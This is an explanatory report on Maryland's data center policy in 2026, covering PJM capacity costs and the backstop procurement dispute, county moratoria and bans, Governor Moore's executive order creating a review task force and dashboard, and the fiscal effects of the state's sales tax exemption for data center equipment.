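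The law is also meant to improve the forecasts used in PJM's auctions. The PSC must set up a registry of large customers by July 1, 2027. Developers must report how they plan to get their power, how much water they will use and where it will come from, and whether they have asked to connect the same project elsewhere. From that date, a utility may not include a large project in its forecast to PJM unless the developer has registered it. The public will see only combined, anonymous figures in an annual report.

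Another part of the law is voluntary. A data center can get faster state permits if it meets at least 80% of its capacity needs by cutting its use at peak times, adding storage, or paying for new power plants nearby. Top-rated projects also get a guarantee that the Department of the Environment will finish its permit review within 12 months. The law does not require developers to cover the costs they create for counties, such as roads and public services (Conduit Street, 2026).

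### The dispute over PJM's emergency purchase

Even at the maximum price, PJM's July auction fell 6,831 MW short of what PJM needed to meet its reliability standard. PJM would have smaller reserves than it wants, though this does not mean it expects blackouts. On July 31, PJM asked FERC to let it fill the gap with a one-time "reliability backstop procurement." PJM would sign contracts of up to 15 years with new sources of capacity and pay an average of no more than $555 per megawatt-day.

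PJM has no authority to bill individual data centers for this, because states control retail rates. It planned to divide the cost among utility areas and let states pass it on to the data centers. It initially assigned 116.5 MW to Potomac Edison, whose territory includes Frederick County, and 18.9 MW to BGE.

The People's Counsel warned that households would have to pay for the capacity if the data centers never opened. None of the seven Maryland projects in the forecast had a formal agreement with a utility, according to Inside Climate News' *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*, published in September 2026. Their developers could therefore leave without paying. The office pointed to Amazon, which had just abandoned plans for a data center at Calvert Cliffs in southern Maryland.

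The office estimated that the plan could cost customers of the two utilities as much as $562 million over 15 years. This worst case assumed that PJM bought the full 6,831 MW at the maximum price. Multiplying Maryland's 135.4 MW by that price for 15 years gives about $411 million, so the office's estimate also depends on other assumptions. Abe Silverman, an energy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Inside Climate News that the estimate was reasonable because bids were likely to approach the maximum.

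The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (OPC) and consumer advocates from three other states and the District of Columbia asked FERC to reject PJM's "backstop" procurement plan. *OPC asks federal regulators to reject PJM ‘backstop’ procurement* argues that PJM had not shown it needed the extra capacity and had no reason to commit customers for 15 years to solve a short-term problem. The advocates preferred to let the utilities and suppliers serving data centers decide how much capacity to buy and take on the financial risk.

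At the same time, the office asked the PSC to protect Marylanders in case FERC approved the plan. PJM would let a utility opt out of its share for customers that agreed to reduce their use at peak times. The office wanted the PSC to require such reductions from any planned data center that had not made a binding commitment to pay. It also wanted the PSC to check utilities' forecasts before PJM received them, since the new registry would not be ready in time.

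PJM replied that the region needed substantial new supply and that the governors of its states, including Maryland's, had supported 15-year contracts. Moore's administration was more favorable to the plan than the People's Counsel, which is independent of the governor. In the Maryland Energy Administration's *Statement on PJM and Member State Action to Bolster Reliability* (2026), the agency's director welcomed the purchase and a second proposal that would let PJM cut power to data centers during shortages if they had not arranged their own capacity.

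Bowring, the market monitor, wanted a more complete separation. Under his proposal, data centers would arrange their own power or buy it in a separate auction, so their demand would no longer affect the price for everyone else. Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies promised at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from the cost of their data centers, but Bowring told Utility Dive that they could not keep this promise under PJM's current rules.

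FERC largely accepted PJM's plan on September 29 but suspended it for five months for further review of how PJM would divide the costs, how much financial security suppliers would have to provide, and what would happen if a utility left PJM (Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts and Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Procurement Proposal* (2026)). PJM filed a revised version on October 29 and now plans to begin the purchase on March 1, 2027. The revised plan would divide the cost according to how much each area's large customers add to demand between summer 2026 and the 2028/29 delivery year (PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026)).

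The purchase may be much smaller than PJM first proposed. Utilities have since lowered their forecasts of demand from large customers, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think PJM might need as little as 630 MW, according to *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). A purchase that small would make the $562 million estimate far too high, but it would also support the People's Counsel's complaint that the forecasts were unreliable. The lower forecasts do not change the July auction result, so the $325 price will still take effect in June 2028.

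## How did opposition spread across Maryland's counties?

Higher electricity bills gave people all over Maryland a reason to dislike data centers, but they had little say over PJM. They had more influence over their county governments, which control zoning. In April 2026, *Maryland Moratoria* (2026), an inventory of data center moratoria, listed pauses in only two counties, Prince George's and Baltimore County. By September 22, the day before Moore signed his executive order, Montgomery, Frederick, Harford, Howard and Anne Arundel counties and Baltimore City had also adopted a pause or a ban. These eight are the state's most populous local jurisdictions, and almost 80% of Marylanders lived in them at the 2020 census. Nearly all the large-scale construction was in Frederick County, so the other seven were mostly blocking proposals rather than stopping work already under way.

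### Prince George's County

The Prince George's County Council started by creating a task force on April 15, 2025, to recommend where data centers could go and under what rules. The task force also had to examine their effects on electricity demand, air, water, woodland and surrounding neighborhoods. The county put applications on hold while the task force worked, according to the county's *Executive Order No. 1* (2026).

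The council added its own pause on September 16, 2025, suspending preliminary plans of subdivision that included a data center. These plans show how a developer will divide a site. The pause was to last 180 days or until the council passed comprehensive legislation, and it expired in March 2026.

On January 23, 2026, Prince George's County Executive Aisha Braveboy separately ordered county staff to stop accepting, considering or processing permit applications for data centers until April 30, because the council needed more time to review the task force's report. The county's *Executive Order No. 15-2026* (2026), dated June 29, when the report was seven months old, renewed the hold and gave the same reason.

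The Prince George's County Council voted for a two-year moratorium on data center development on July 7. Wala Blegay, a council member who had served on the task force, said its work had left her with unanswered questions, including how data centers would affect the county's water. The Prince George's Chamber of Commerce supported careful planning but told the council that two years was too long. Tim Adams cast the only vote against, according to AFRO's *Prince George's County Council passes two-year moratorium on data center development* (2026). WTOP News' *Prince George's Co. extends pause on hyperscale data center development* (2026) describes the moratorium as applying to hyperscale data centers, so it may not cover every project.

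Counted from the vote, the two-year moratorium would end in July 2028, but it could end much sooner because the council provided for lifting it once the county adopts regulations for the industry. Council member Wanika Fisher has introduced a bill with such regulations, which would set a minimum size for data center campuses and minimum distances from homes. Council Chair Krystal Oriadha opposes lifting the moratorium, and Fisher leaves office in December 2026, according to WCBM's *Prince George's County debates data center regulations amid moratorium, public opposition* (2026).

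Developers want to build a data center campus called Brightseat Park on the site of Landover Mall, which closed in 2002. A 2021 law allowed them to proceed without another council vote. The council closed this loophole in the fall of 2026, so the project now needs its approval, according to WCBM's *Landover data center project faces new hurdle* (2026). Council member Shayla Adams-Stafford indicated that this could make it extremely difficult for the project to proceed.

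### Montgomery County

Montgomery County's zoning code had no category for data centers and classified them as cable communications systems, which companies could put anywhere in the county. A proposed change, Zoning Text Amendment 26-01, would allow them only in industrial zones and require a conditional-use review of each one. Council President Natali Fani-González welcomed a pause as a chance to finish the amendment, according to MoCo Monitor's *Elrich Signs Six-Month Data Center Development Moratorium* (2026).

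Montgomery County Executive Marc Elrich signed an order on June 12 that stops the county from accepting or processing permit applications for new data centers for six months, until about December 12, 2026. In its announcement, Montgomery County (2026) cited the demands of hyperscale data centers on the electric grid and water supplies, and the risk of brownouts.

Elrich said the order would not affect the planning board's work with Atmosphere Data Centers, which has a project in the county (WTOP News' *Montgomery County rolls out six-month moratorium on data center permits* (2026)). A developer could therefore use the six months to get through planning review, even though it could not get a permit.

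Council member Will Jawando had introduced a bill for a two-year moratorium. Later in June he won the Democratic primary to succeed Elrich. Mike Tidwell, who runs the Chesapeake Climate Action Network and lives in the county, thinks Jawando's position on data centers helped him win. It was a crowded race, though, and Tidwell campaigns against data centers himself.

### Frederick County

Frederick County already had a large data center development, so people there were arguing about how far it should spread. On December 23, 2025, the county council passed a new map for the area around Eastalco. The map rezoned 838 acres for data centers, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. The resulting zone was almost twice the size that the county's planning commission had recommended. Stimpson (2026) reported in *How One Maryland Community Is Fighting Data Centers and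 Defending Democracy* that developers could build within 500 feet of neighborhoods, nursing homes and schools. Stimpson wrote the article for the magazine of the Sierra Club, whose local group opposed the map.

Supporters presented the same map as a restriction. Jenn Alcorn, a council candidate, said it would reduce the total acreage open to data centers by keeping them out of industrial zones elsewhere in the county. Opponents were more concerned about Adamstown, where the map let data centers expand onto farmland. Both descriptions are accurate, but the map benefited people in other parts of the county and burdened those near Adamstown.

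Elizabeth Bauer, a retired human resources director, formed a committee to put the map to a vote. The committee needed 15,611 valid signatures, or 7% of the county's registered voters, by March 20. More than 300 people signed up for training, and volunteers collected signatures door to door and outside grocery stores during a snowy winter. The county Farm Bureau and the local League of Women Voters joined environmental groups in support. The committee submitted 24,053 signatures, and election officials accepted 21,029 of them.

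The courts blocked Frederick County's data center referendum partly because the county's charter did not allow the vote. The Supreme Court of Maryland's *In the Matter of Frederick County Data Center Referendum Committee* (2026) also upheld a finding that the petition lacked the "full and accurate text of the law", so the petition could have failed even if the charter had allowed a vote.

No other Maryland county voted on data centers in November 2026 either. *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (Houghtaling, 2026) counted 41 measures across ten states, none of them in Maryland.

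In the June primary, Frederick residents could still vote on the politicians responsible. Council President Brad Young came third in a Democratic race for two at-large nominations. Tiffany Grant, a newcomer who opposed the new map, came first. In the district that includes Adamstown, Louisa Conklin beat Alcorn after promising to reverse the council's decision. But Renee Knapp won the second at-large nomination despite having supported the map, according to WTOP News' *Data center frustrations cause upheaval in Maryland county primaries*.

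A political action committee called Momentum Maryland spent more than $43,000 on mailings for Young, Knapp and Alcorn. All of its $190,000 came from a similarly named corporation that has a Washington post office box and is not registered to do business in Maryland. Alcorn said her campaign had no contact with the committee.

Frederick County Executive Jessica Fitzwater signed two executive orders on July 1, a week after the primary and a day after the court ruling. One stopped the county from accepting or processing new applications for data centers and electrical substations until December 31, 2026, to allow time for the state's study of the industry. The other required developers to register their expected energy use with the PSC before continuing in the county's review (Gibson (2026), in *Frederick County Pauses New Data Center Development*).

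Rick Weldon, president of the county's chamber of commerce, thought Fitzwater was responding to the primary, while her spokesperson pointed to the court ruling. Fitzwater herself also cited the petition, saying the number of people who signed it showed her that many residents had "real concerns" about data centers, according to WCBM's *More Maryland counties take action, pausing data center development* (2026). Although the petition failed in court, it helped bring about a pause, which its organizers had not asked for.

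Catellus, the firm managing the Eastalco development, applied for a development rights and responsibilities agreement, which usually protects a developer from later rule changes in return for commitments to the county. Fitzwater had restarted negotiations over community benefits in July, but she rejected the application on or around September 14, according to Frederick Pulse's *County Executive Rejects Community Benefits Agreement* (2026).

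### Pauses and bans elsewhere

Some other local governments also acted because their rules were outdated or too permissive. Baltimore County was concerned that a 2024 bill had given data centers broad zoning options before anyone studied how much electricity and water they would use. Christiana Rigby, who sponsored Howard County's pause, said the relevant rules dated from around 1993.

Baltimore County's original data center pause would have ended by January 1, 2027. A proposal called for continuing it through the end of 2027 (CBS News, 2026, *Baltimore County to vote on extending data center moratorium until December 2027*), and the council voted on September 22 to extend it for another year (Bansil, 2026, *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County*). Anne Arundel County's council had considered a ban but voted unanimously the night before for a 15-month moratorium (Gellman,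 2026, *Anne Arundel County opts for 15-month data center moratorium over outright ban*).

| Jurisdiction | Date | Measure | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore County | February 2, 2026; extended September 22 | Pause on development plans, zoning petitions and permits for data centers | Through the end of 2027 |
| Baltimore City | Before the June 2026 primary | Pause | Temporary |
| Howard County | June 2026 | Pause on new data centers while the county studies their effects | Temporary |
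| Harford County | By early July 2026 | Ban | Permanent |
| Anne Arundel County | September 21, 2026 | Pause on new data centers, but not on expanding existing ones | 15 months |

Harford County Executive Bob Cassilly said the county had looked carefully and was "just not able to both protect the citizens and accommodate these data centers." Most other counties treated the issue as possibly solvable with better rules. A moratorium gives them time to write those rules, but it also postpones the decision, which a new council will make in several counties.

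### What residents objected to

Harford County's data center ban began with a dispute over a golf course, where the owner proposed a hyperscale campus next to 17 acres belonging to Bryan Cornell. Cornell and Krissy Flatau, both newcomers to politics, started the movement that pushed local lawmakers to enact the ban, according to Bansil (2026) in *How 2 political outsiders led the push for Maryland's first data center ban*.

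Residents of Lusby, in southern Maryland's Calvert County, already lived near a nuclear power plant and a liquefied natural gas terminal. Amazon was considering a data center near the nuclear plant, and a second developer, Natelli Holdings, proposed another near the plant and a state park. Melissa Emmal, a county resident who posted videos about the plans, told Maryland Matters that people in Lusby felt they had already done "their fair share of hosting infrastructure."

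People across Calvert County also complained of secrecy, because county officials had not discussed the proposals openly before the companies announced them. Emmal's petition for a two-year pause gathered nearly 10,000 signatures, but the county commissioners rejected a pause several times, including in a 3–2 vote in April.

All three commissioners who voted against the pause in April lost their Republican primaries in June. One lost to Kenneth Lee, whose slogan was "Stop the Data Centers" and who had no opponent in the general election. This is better evidence than the Frederick results that politicians could lose their seats over data centers, because every commissioner on one side of a recorded vote lost. But one of the winners, Jason Scaggs, was open to a data center at Calvert Cliffs and mainly criticized the lack of transparency, so some voters may have objected more to how the county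 handled the proposals than to the data centers themselves. Amazon later dropped its plan.

Noise, light and the loss of farmland were more prominent concerns in Frederick County, where people could already see construction. Steve Black, who has farmed there for about 24 years and leads the Sugarloaf Alliance, a conservation group, told a local television station that he worried about hearing the data centers and was certain their lights would brighten the sky on cloudy nights. The county requires data centers to meet noise and vibration standards, limit light pollution and keep a distance from homes, but these rules did not reassure Black.

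Black's objection to building on farmland would be harder to meet with better standards because, he argued, nobody can turn a data center back into a farm, whereas a company can redevelop an old industrial site. That is why the old smelter caused less trouble for the county than the later expansion around it. Black did not want to ban data centers everywhere. He compared them to sewage treatment plants, which people need but governments regulate before construction.

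### The argument for tax revenue

Officials who wanted to keep data centers as an option mostly talked about money. In Prince George's, Fisher said the county had growing budget problems and "I don't see where the money is coming from." She said data centers were worth discussing but did not promise they were the answer. Braveboy had also pointed to the economic benefits of data centers, even though she signed the January order keeping applications for them on hold.

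Council member Sydney Harrison said that data centers provided over 42% of the local tax base in neighboring jurisdictions with more than 200 of them. A Maryland county could not expect nearly that share from one or two campuses. Harrison used the example to argue for caution, because he had seen how close those data centers were to homes and did not think anyone understood their effects over the next 20 years.

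The Eastalco development in Frederick County had produced more than $50 million in recordation tax by July 2026. Counties collect this tax when people record deeds and mortgages, so they can receive it long before a data center opens, but it is not a steady annual income. Alcorn argued that a larger commercial tax base would help the county give residents tax relief. She lost her primary, but the race involved several candidates and many issues, so the result does not show how many voters rejected that argument.

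### Pressure on the state

By September, less than two months before Moore's reelection vote, environmental groups were asking the state government to sharply slow the growth of data centers and create a statewide policy, according to *Maryland Under Pressure as Local Moratoriums Supercharge Opposition to Data Centers* (Azhar, 2026). A county pause could keep a data center off a particular site, but it could not stop the developer from trying the next county.

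Some legislators were moving in the same direction. C.T. Wilson, a Democratic delegate from Charles County who was about to move to the state Senate, said data centers were "pretty much the top issue" he heard about while campaigning. A company had proposed reopening a closed coal plant in the county and converting it to natural gas to power a data center. Wilson said he was open to a statewide pause until Maryland understood the effects. Tidwell predicted that the General Assembly would see more than one moratorium or ban bill when it met in January 2027.

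## What does the September 2026 executive order require?

Moore issued an executive order on September 23, 2026, in response to the calls for a statewide policy. It requires state agencies to review large data centers against common standards and publish their conclusions. It does not pause construction, and it leaves the final decision to counties.

CBS News' *Moore signs executive order establishing Maryland's data center policy* lists the order's main parts as a standardized review process, a Maryland Data Center Task Force and an online Data Center Dashboard. The order also bans secret deals between state agencies and developers, according to *Md. Gov. Moore Skips Data Center Moratorium, Adds Task Force Instead* (2026) in Marcellus Drilling News, a natural gas trade newsletter.

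### Which data centers does it cover?

The order covers proposed data centers of 25 MW or more. About 20,000 homes use 25 MW on average. The Utility RELIEF Act uses the same threshold for large-load customers, so most data centers that go through the review should also have to pay the special electricity rates.

The task force reviews a project only if its developer seeks state permits, incentives or other support. This condition probably excludes very few projects of this size, because a developer could turn down state incentives but would almost certainly need a stormwater or air permit.

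A project might more easily stay under 25 MW if the task force counted its buildings separately. Four buildings of 20 MW each would use 80 MW together, but none would reach the threshold on its own. The PSC faced the same problem in 2023, when Aligned wanted it to count 168 generators separately. Data center campuses often grow one building at a time, so the order's reach depends partly on whether the task force applies the threshold to each building or to the whole campus.

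The order applies to proposals, so it does not reopen the approvals of data centers already operating or under construction. Amazon and Aligned already have air permits for their generators on the old Eastalco site in Frederick County, but their two projects account for less than a quarter of the 2,400 MW planned there. Later buildings could still come before the task force when their developers apply for permits.

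### What standards do agencies apply?

Gibson lists five areas the task force will evaluate: protection of ratepayers and the power grid, economic benefits, community input, environmental protection and transparency. The environmental principles include limits on water use, greenhouse gas emissions and polluted stormwater, according to *Governor Moore Issues Executive Order on Data Centers* (2026), a statement from the Chesapeake Bay Foundation, an environmental group.

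Some of these principles overlap with existing permits more than others. Builders already need state approval for their stormwater controls, so the stormwater principle may change little. By contrast, if a data center buys its water from a county system, the state would have no withdrawal permit through which to enforce a limit, though the task force could examine the center's water use.

The principle on greenhouse gases could also go further than current permits. An air permit for backup generators covers only exhaust at the site, but most of a data center's emissions come from the power plants that supply its electricity, which may be in another state. If the task force counts those emissions, a data center that runs on new solar power and batteries would do better than one that relies on gas plants, even if their backup generators are identical.

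Economic benefits are one of the five areas the review covers, so a developer can point to construction jobs and local tax revenue. The task force will have to weigh these against effects that are hard to compare with them, such as higher demand on the grid or the loss of farmland, and reasonable reviewers could reach different conclusions about the same project.

### What can the task force decide?

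The task force brings together several state agencies and issues a public determination on each project, which Marcellus Drilling News describes as grading. A bad grade could embarrass a developer or persuade a county to reject the project, but the county still makes the final decision.

The determination also cannot change the law on permits. The Department of the Environment issues air permits under the air pollution laws, and an executive order cannot add a new legal reason to refuse one. If a developer's generators meet every air pollution rule, the department cannot refuse a permit because the task force concludes that the developer ignored the neighbors. The department could refuse a permit if the review uncovered a violation of those laws, but it already had that power.

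The state has more freedom over support it doesn't have to give. If an agency can choose whether to offer a grant, a loan or the use of state land, Moore can tell it to consider the task force's findings. But the sales tax exemption is in a statute, so Moore cannot use the review to withhold it from data centers that qualify. He needs the General Assembly to repeal it.

For the same reason, the order cannot undo the 2024 law that exempted backup generators from PSC review. The task force can examine a data center's generators, but the developer still does not need the certificate that Aligned spent months trying to avoid.

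Office of Governor Wes Moore's *Governor Moore Signs Executive Order Codifying Responsible Data Center Development Framework* (2026) uses the word "codifying," which usually means writing something into statute. An executive order is less permanent because Moore or a later governor can withdraw it without a vote, as happens routinely with emergency orders. Office of Governor Wes Moore's *Executive Orders* lists an order on extreme heat that Moore issued on June 30, 2026, and rescinded a week later. The legislature would have to act to make the data center review permanent or to give the task force a veto.

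### How would a 100-megawatt proposal go through the review?

Suppose a developer wants to build a 100 MW data center on farmland in a county with no moratorium. The data center would use as much electricity as about 80,000 homes do on average. If it had as many generators per megawatt as Amazon's Frederick County project, it would have 33 generators.

| Step | Who decides | Can it stop the data center? |
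|---|---|---|
| Rezoning and site plan | County | Yes |
| State review | Data Center Task Force | Not by itself |
| Dashboard entry | State | No |
| Environmental permits | Department of the Environment | Yes, if the project does not meet the legal requirements |
| Optional state grants or other support | State agencies | Only if the developer cannot afford to build without them |
| Connection to the grid | Utility, under PSC supervision | It can delay the project or make it too expensive |
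| On-site power plant, if the developer wants one | PSC | The PSC can refuse the power plant, but not the data center |

The developer's application for an air permit for its generators brings the project before the task force. The task force would want to know who pays for the extra electricity demand. At the price from PJM's July 2026 auction, 100 MW of capacity costs about $11.9 million a year ($325 × 100 × 365). Other customers would have to pay this if the data center never opened, so the task force could give the developer credit for a binding commitment to its utility. The PSC would still decide what the utility may charge.

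Suppose the developer plans to buy water from the county and cool the computers by evaporation, which uses more water but less electricity than some alternatives. The task force might conclude that the county couldn't supply enough water in a dry summer. The developer could then change the cooling system. If it refused, the county could reject the project or approve it despite the task force's conclusion.

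This sort of advice would be most useful to counties that would otherwise have to hire engineers to assess a data center. It would also show county councils how the same agencies had judged similar projects elsewhere.

However, a developer usually needs the right zoning before it applies for state permits. If the permit application starts the review, the county council may vote on the farmland before the task force has said anything about the project. The county would still have to approve the site plan, but by then it would mostly be checking details. The review would help the council more if the developer asked for state support early, or if the council waited for the determination before voting on the zoning.

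### What will the public be able to see?

The dashboard will track proposed data centers and show each one's expected electricity and water use, Gibson reported. Until now, residents have depended on commercial trackers, environmental groups and news reports for this information.

The dashboard should also give the public more detail than the PSC's planned registry of large customers, which will not identify individual projects. Residents could learn from the registry's annual report how much demand Maryland expects from large customers, and from the dashboard how much of it would come from a nearby project.

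The figures will be estimates, and a developer may change its plans after the review. In its *Legislative Priorities*, Nature Forward asks the state to go further by tracking data centers' electricity and water use and monitoring the air around their diesel generators. Without data from operating sites, nobody could use the dashboard to check whether a developer had kept its promises.

The ban on secret deals responds to complaints about nondisclosure agreements, in which officials promise to keep a company's plans confidential. Companies want secrecy because, if their plans were known, a competitor might buy the land or its price might rise. Nature Forward argues that these agreements and a lack of transparency in the PSC's certificate process have kept communities and even local governments from knowing who is behind large projects. The legislature considered a bill on such agreements in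 2026, Senate Bill 853, but did not pass it.

Moore's ban on nondisclosure agreements applies to state agencies because he can instruct them. A county can still sign one unless its own rules or a state statute forbid it, so the ban would not have settled the dispute in Calvert County, where residents accused county officials of failing to discuss data center proposals openly. Maryland's public records law also protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so some documents may stay private even when an agency has not promised the developer confidentiality.

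### How did people respond?

The Chesapeake Bay Foundation called the order "a step in the right direction". Its Maryland director, Allison Colden, liked the promise of one statewide standard for reviews. She said the public deserved to know how much water and power data centers would use, how much they would pollute, and how developers would address these effects before and after construction. But the foundation still had concerns about "where, whether, and how" Maryland should build data centers, and it planned to keep working on these concerns with Moore and the legislature.

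Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that campaigns against data centers across the country, thought the order was too weak. A month earlier, it had organized a letter from 64 environmental, consumer and community groups asking Moore and the legislature for a moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, according to Food & Water Watch's *60+ MD Groups Urge Moore, Legislature to Pass Data Center Moratorium* (2026). In the letter, Food & Water Watch's *MD State Data Center Moratorium Group Sign On Letter* (2026), the groups argued that local governments make almost all the decisions while everyone in Maryland feels the effects. They wanted the moratorium to last until the state had assessed the harm and passed adequate laws.

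The order addresses part of this complaint, since state agencies will examine effects that cross county lines. But it does not stop a county from approving a project that raises other people's electricity bills, and developers can keep building while the state studies the industry.

The letter asked Moore to support legislation, and the General Assembly does not return until January 13, 2027. So Moore could not have given the groups the law they wanted in September, but he could have endorsed it, as he endorsed repealing the tax exemption. *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan* (Willis and Wintrode, 2026) reported that he did not call for a pause or a ban.

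Marcellus Drilling News joked that the lack of a moratorium had "disappointed just about everybody". It accused Food & Water Watch of really wanting to block the gas-fired power plants that would supply the data centers. The newsletter's readers have an interest in those plants, but a pause on data centers would reduce the expected demand for electricity and weaken the case for building new plants of any kind.

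A month before the order, the counties' association said it wanted the state to give local governments a meaningful role and protect taxpayers (Conduit Street). The order gives counties that role by leaving the final decision to them. Whether it protects taxpayers is less certain, because a review does not require a developer to pay for the roads and public services its project needs. A county would have to negotiate those payments itself, perhaps using the task force's findings as support.

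The data center industry opposed both a moratorium and the repeal of the tax exemption during the 2026 legislative session. In April, the Data Center Alliance of Maryland said it had worked to show legislators how the bills aimed at the industry would damage its development in the state. Moore's September announcement did not include a moratorium, but it opposed the industry's position on the exemption. A single state review could still suit large companies if it made the process more predictable, as Moore's office had promised them in 2024. It would suit them less if it added months without replacing any existing step.

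Construction unions also had reason to prefer a review to a pause, since their members do not get paid for projects on hold. Willis and Wintrode described Moore as balancing an industry with labor support against environmentalists and community groups who wanted more regulation. The order lets him offer something to both sides, but if the task force gives a large union-built project an unfavorable determination, his agencies will still have to decide whether to support it.

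### What has happened since September?

As of early December 2026, no news outlet had reported that the task force had issued a determination or that the dashboard had gone online. One reason may be that few developers could move forward. Eight of Maryland's largest local jurisdictions had a pause or a ban in place when Moore signed the order, and a company has less reason to apply for state permits while the county refuses to consider its project.

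Montgomery County's six-month moratorium ends around December 12, and Frederick County's pause on new applications runs until December 31. If the counties let them expire, developers could submit proposals there again, which may give the task force more to do.

On October 1, eight days after the data center order, Moore signed another to speed up state permits and licenses, according to the Office of Governor Wes Moore. The task force will have to finish its reviews within 12 months if agencies are to use its findings for data centers that qualify for the Utility RELIEF Act's faster permits.

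## What would Maryland gain or lose by repealing the tax exemption?

Repealing the sales tax exemption, the other half of Moore's September announcement, needs a vote of the General Assembly. Repeal would bring in sales tax from the data centers that still came to Maryland, but the state and its counties would lose the other taxes they would have collected from any that went elsewhere. Whether Maryland gains or loses depends on how many developers would leave over a 6% tax, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

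### How the exemption works

Maryland charges 6% sales tax on most goods, but since July 1, 2020, qualifying data centers have not had to pay it on their equipment. The statute, reproduced on the legal reference site Counsel Stack, exempts servers and other hardware, software, cooling systems, and electrical equipment such as generators, batteries and substations. Data centers still pay sales tax on the electricity they use, according to the Maryland Department of Commerce's *Data Center Maryland Sales and Use Tax Exemption Incentive Program*.

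To qualify, a company must spend at least $5 million on equipment and create at least five jobs within three years of applying. The spending minimum is $2 million in Baltimore City, nine counties with weaker economies, and federally designated opportunity zones. The jobs must be new, permanent and full-time, and pay at least 150% of the state minimum wage. That wage floor is now $22.50 an hour, or about $46,800 a year.

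The exemption lasts up to 10 years, or 20 if the company invests at least $250 million. The company must renew its exemption certificate every year. If it breaks its commitments, the Department of Commerce can revoke the certificate, and the Comptroller, the state's tax collector, can recover the unpaid tax.

Maryland's exemption requires the same minimum number of jobs from a billion-dollar data center as from a $5 million one. Virginia's rules were much stricter when Maryland's law passed. The state required an investment of $150 million and, in most places, 50 jobs, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Sales and Use Tax and Personal Property Tax* (2020).

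Moore inherited the exemption. The Senate passed it 45–0, according to LegiScan's *MD SB397* (2020), and it became law without the signature of Moore's predecessor, Larry Hogan. Steve Hershey, now the Senate's Republican leader, was one of its two sponsors. Julie Palakovich Carr, the Democratic delegate who led the 2026 attempt at repeal, was a sponsor of another 2020 bill that, as amended, included the same exemption. That bill would also have taxed lobbying and telemarketing services.

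### What has it cost?

By February 2026, the Department of Commerce had approved ten data centers for the exemption and denied three, with one application pending. These figures come from the official analysis of Palakovich Carr's repeal bill, the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Sales and Use Tax and Property Tax* (2026). Legislative Services expected repeal to raise revenue, possibly by a significant amount, but could not estimate the increase. It reported that neither Commerce nor the Comptroller had data on how much tax the ten data centers had avoided.

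In her written statement in the Maryland General Assembly's *Testimony* on the bill, Palakovich Carr gave figures that she attributed to Commerce. She put the exemption's total cost at more than $22.2 million, with the annual cost rising from $916,000 at the start to $11.3 million in 2024. All of the savings went to four companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, which created 276 permanent jobs. That works out to about $80,000 per job.

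Companies must keep records of the tax they avoid and let Commerce inspect them, so the department may have compiled totals that the analysts did not receive. It may also have had no totals to supply. Maryland does not publish a total. Greg LeRoy, who directs Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies and supports repeal, counted it among 13 such states (LeRoy (2026), in *Testimony of Greg LeRoy*).

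If Palakovich Carr's numbers are right, the exemption has cost Maryland little so far. The 2024 cost equals the tax on about $188 million of equipment and is less than 0.2% of the roughly $6.1 billion the state expected from the sales tax in fiscal 2026. But she estimates the servers for a single hyperscale data center cost between $600 million and $1 billion, so exempting one new building could cost the state more than the whole program did in its first years.

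### A billion dollars of servers

If a company opened a data center in Maryland and bought $1 billion of servers, the 6% sales tax would be $60 million. With the exemption, the company pays none of that tax.

Operators usually replace servers every three to five years. If the company replaces all of its servers once, at the same price, it avoids another $60 million in tax, for a total of $120 million. An investment this large qualifies for the exemption for 20 years. If the company bought a new set every five years, it would buy four sets in that time and avoid $240 million.

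Without the exemption, most of the $60 million would go to the state's general fund. About $7 million would go to the Blueprint for Maryland's Future Fund, which pays for improvements to public schools.

In mid-November, Cleanview counted eight data centers under construction in Maryland. If all eight qualified and each spent within Palakovich Carr's range on servers, the exemption would cost between $288 million and $480 million for their first set of servers alone. This estimate is rough because the buildings differ in size and some may not be hyperscale.

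Other states have had increases like this. The cost of Virginia's exemption rose from $136 million in 2022 to $1.6 billion in 2025, according to LeRoy. He argues that states wrote their exemptions when data centers were much smaller and did not anticipate what companies would spend on AI.

### What do data centers bring in?

Equipment that the state exempts from sales tax can still bring a county a lot of tax revenue. Maryland's counties and municipalities tax business equipment every year, while the state's own rate has been zero since 1984. The 2020 analysis put the average local rate at about 3.17%, so the owner of $1 billion of new servers would owe about $32 million in the first year. The bill would shrink as the servers aged. If their assessed value fell by a fifth of the original price each year, the county would collect about $95 million over five years.

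The 2020 law also lets local governments reduce or waive this property tax. Palakovich Carr found that only Anne Arundel, Howard and Prince George's counties had done so. Her bill would have ended that option, and the counties' association testified against it partly for that reason (Conduit Street's *counties urge local say on data center tax incentives* (2026)). Moore has called for repealing the sales tax exemption, which the legislature could do without changing the counties' power to reduce or waive property tax.

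Industry research emphasizes local revenue. In *Maryland Data Center Report 2020*, published by the technology trade group NetChoice, Mangum, Zorn and Arel (2020) examined four Maryland counties and concluded that one large data center would bring in far more tax than the county would spend on services for it and its employees. That comparison is useful to a county budget office, but it leaves out the state's lost sales tax and any effect on electricity bills.

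Data centers create few permanent jobs for the money involved. In 2020, Commerce expected a large data center to create more than 100 and cited a U.S. Chamber of Commerce study that put the average at 157. A Virginia legislative commission had found about one job for every $6.3 million of capital investment, or about 160 jobs for a billion-dollar project. At that rate, Maryland would give up roughly $375,000 in sales tax on the first set of servers for each job.

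Higher job estimates also count jobs at other businesses. Commerce projected in 2026 that the Eastalco development in Frederick County would support about 15,500 jobs statewide, with more than $1 billion in pay. The Data Center Coalition (2026), the industry's national association, cited a study by the accounting firm PwC that found 7,780 jobs in Maryland's data center industry in 2023. Adding jobs at suppliers and at the businesses where workers spend their wages raised the total to 40,560.

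The coalition also told legislators that each data center job supports six others, but PwC's Maryland figures imply about four. A total of 276 jobs at the companies using the exemption would be less than 4% of the 7,780 jobs in PwC's figures, though the two counts may not include the same kinds of work. So most of the industry's existing jobs in Maryland probably did not depend on the exemption.

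### Why do building unions support data centers?

Building unions care more about the construction work. An electrician who wires one data center can move on to the next, so a campus like Eastalco could provide years of work even though each job is temporary. It could also save some members the commute to Virginia.

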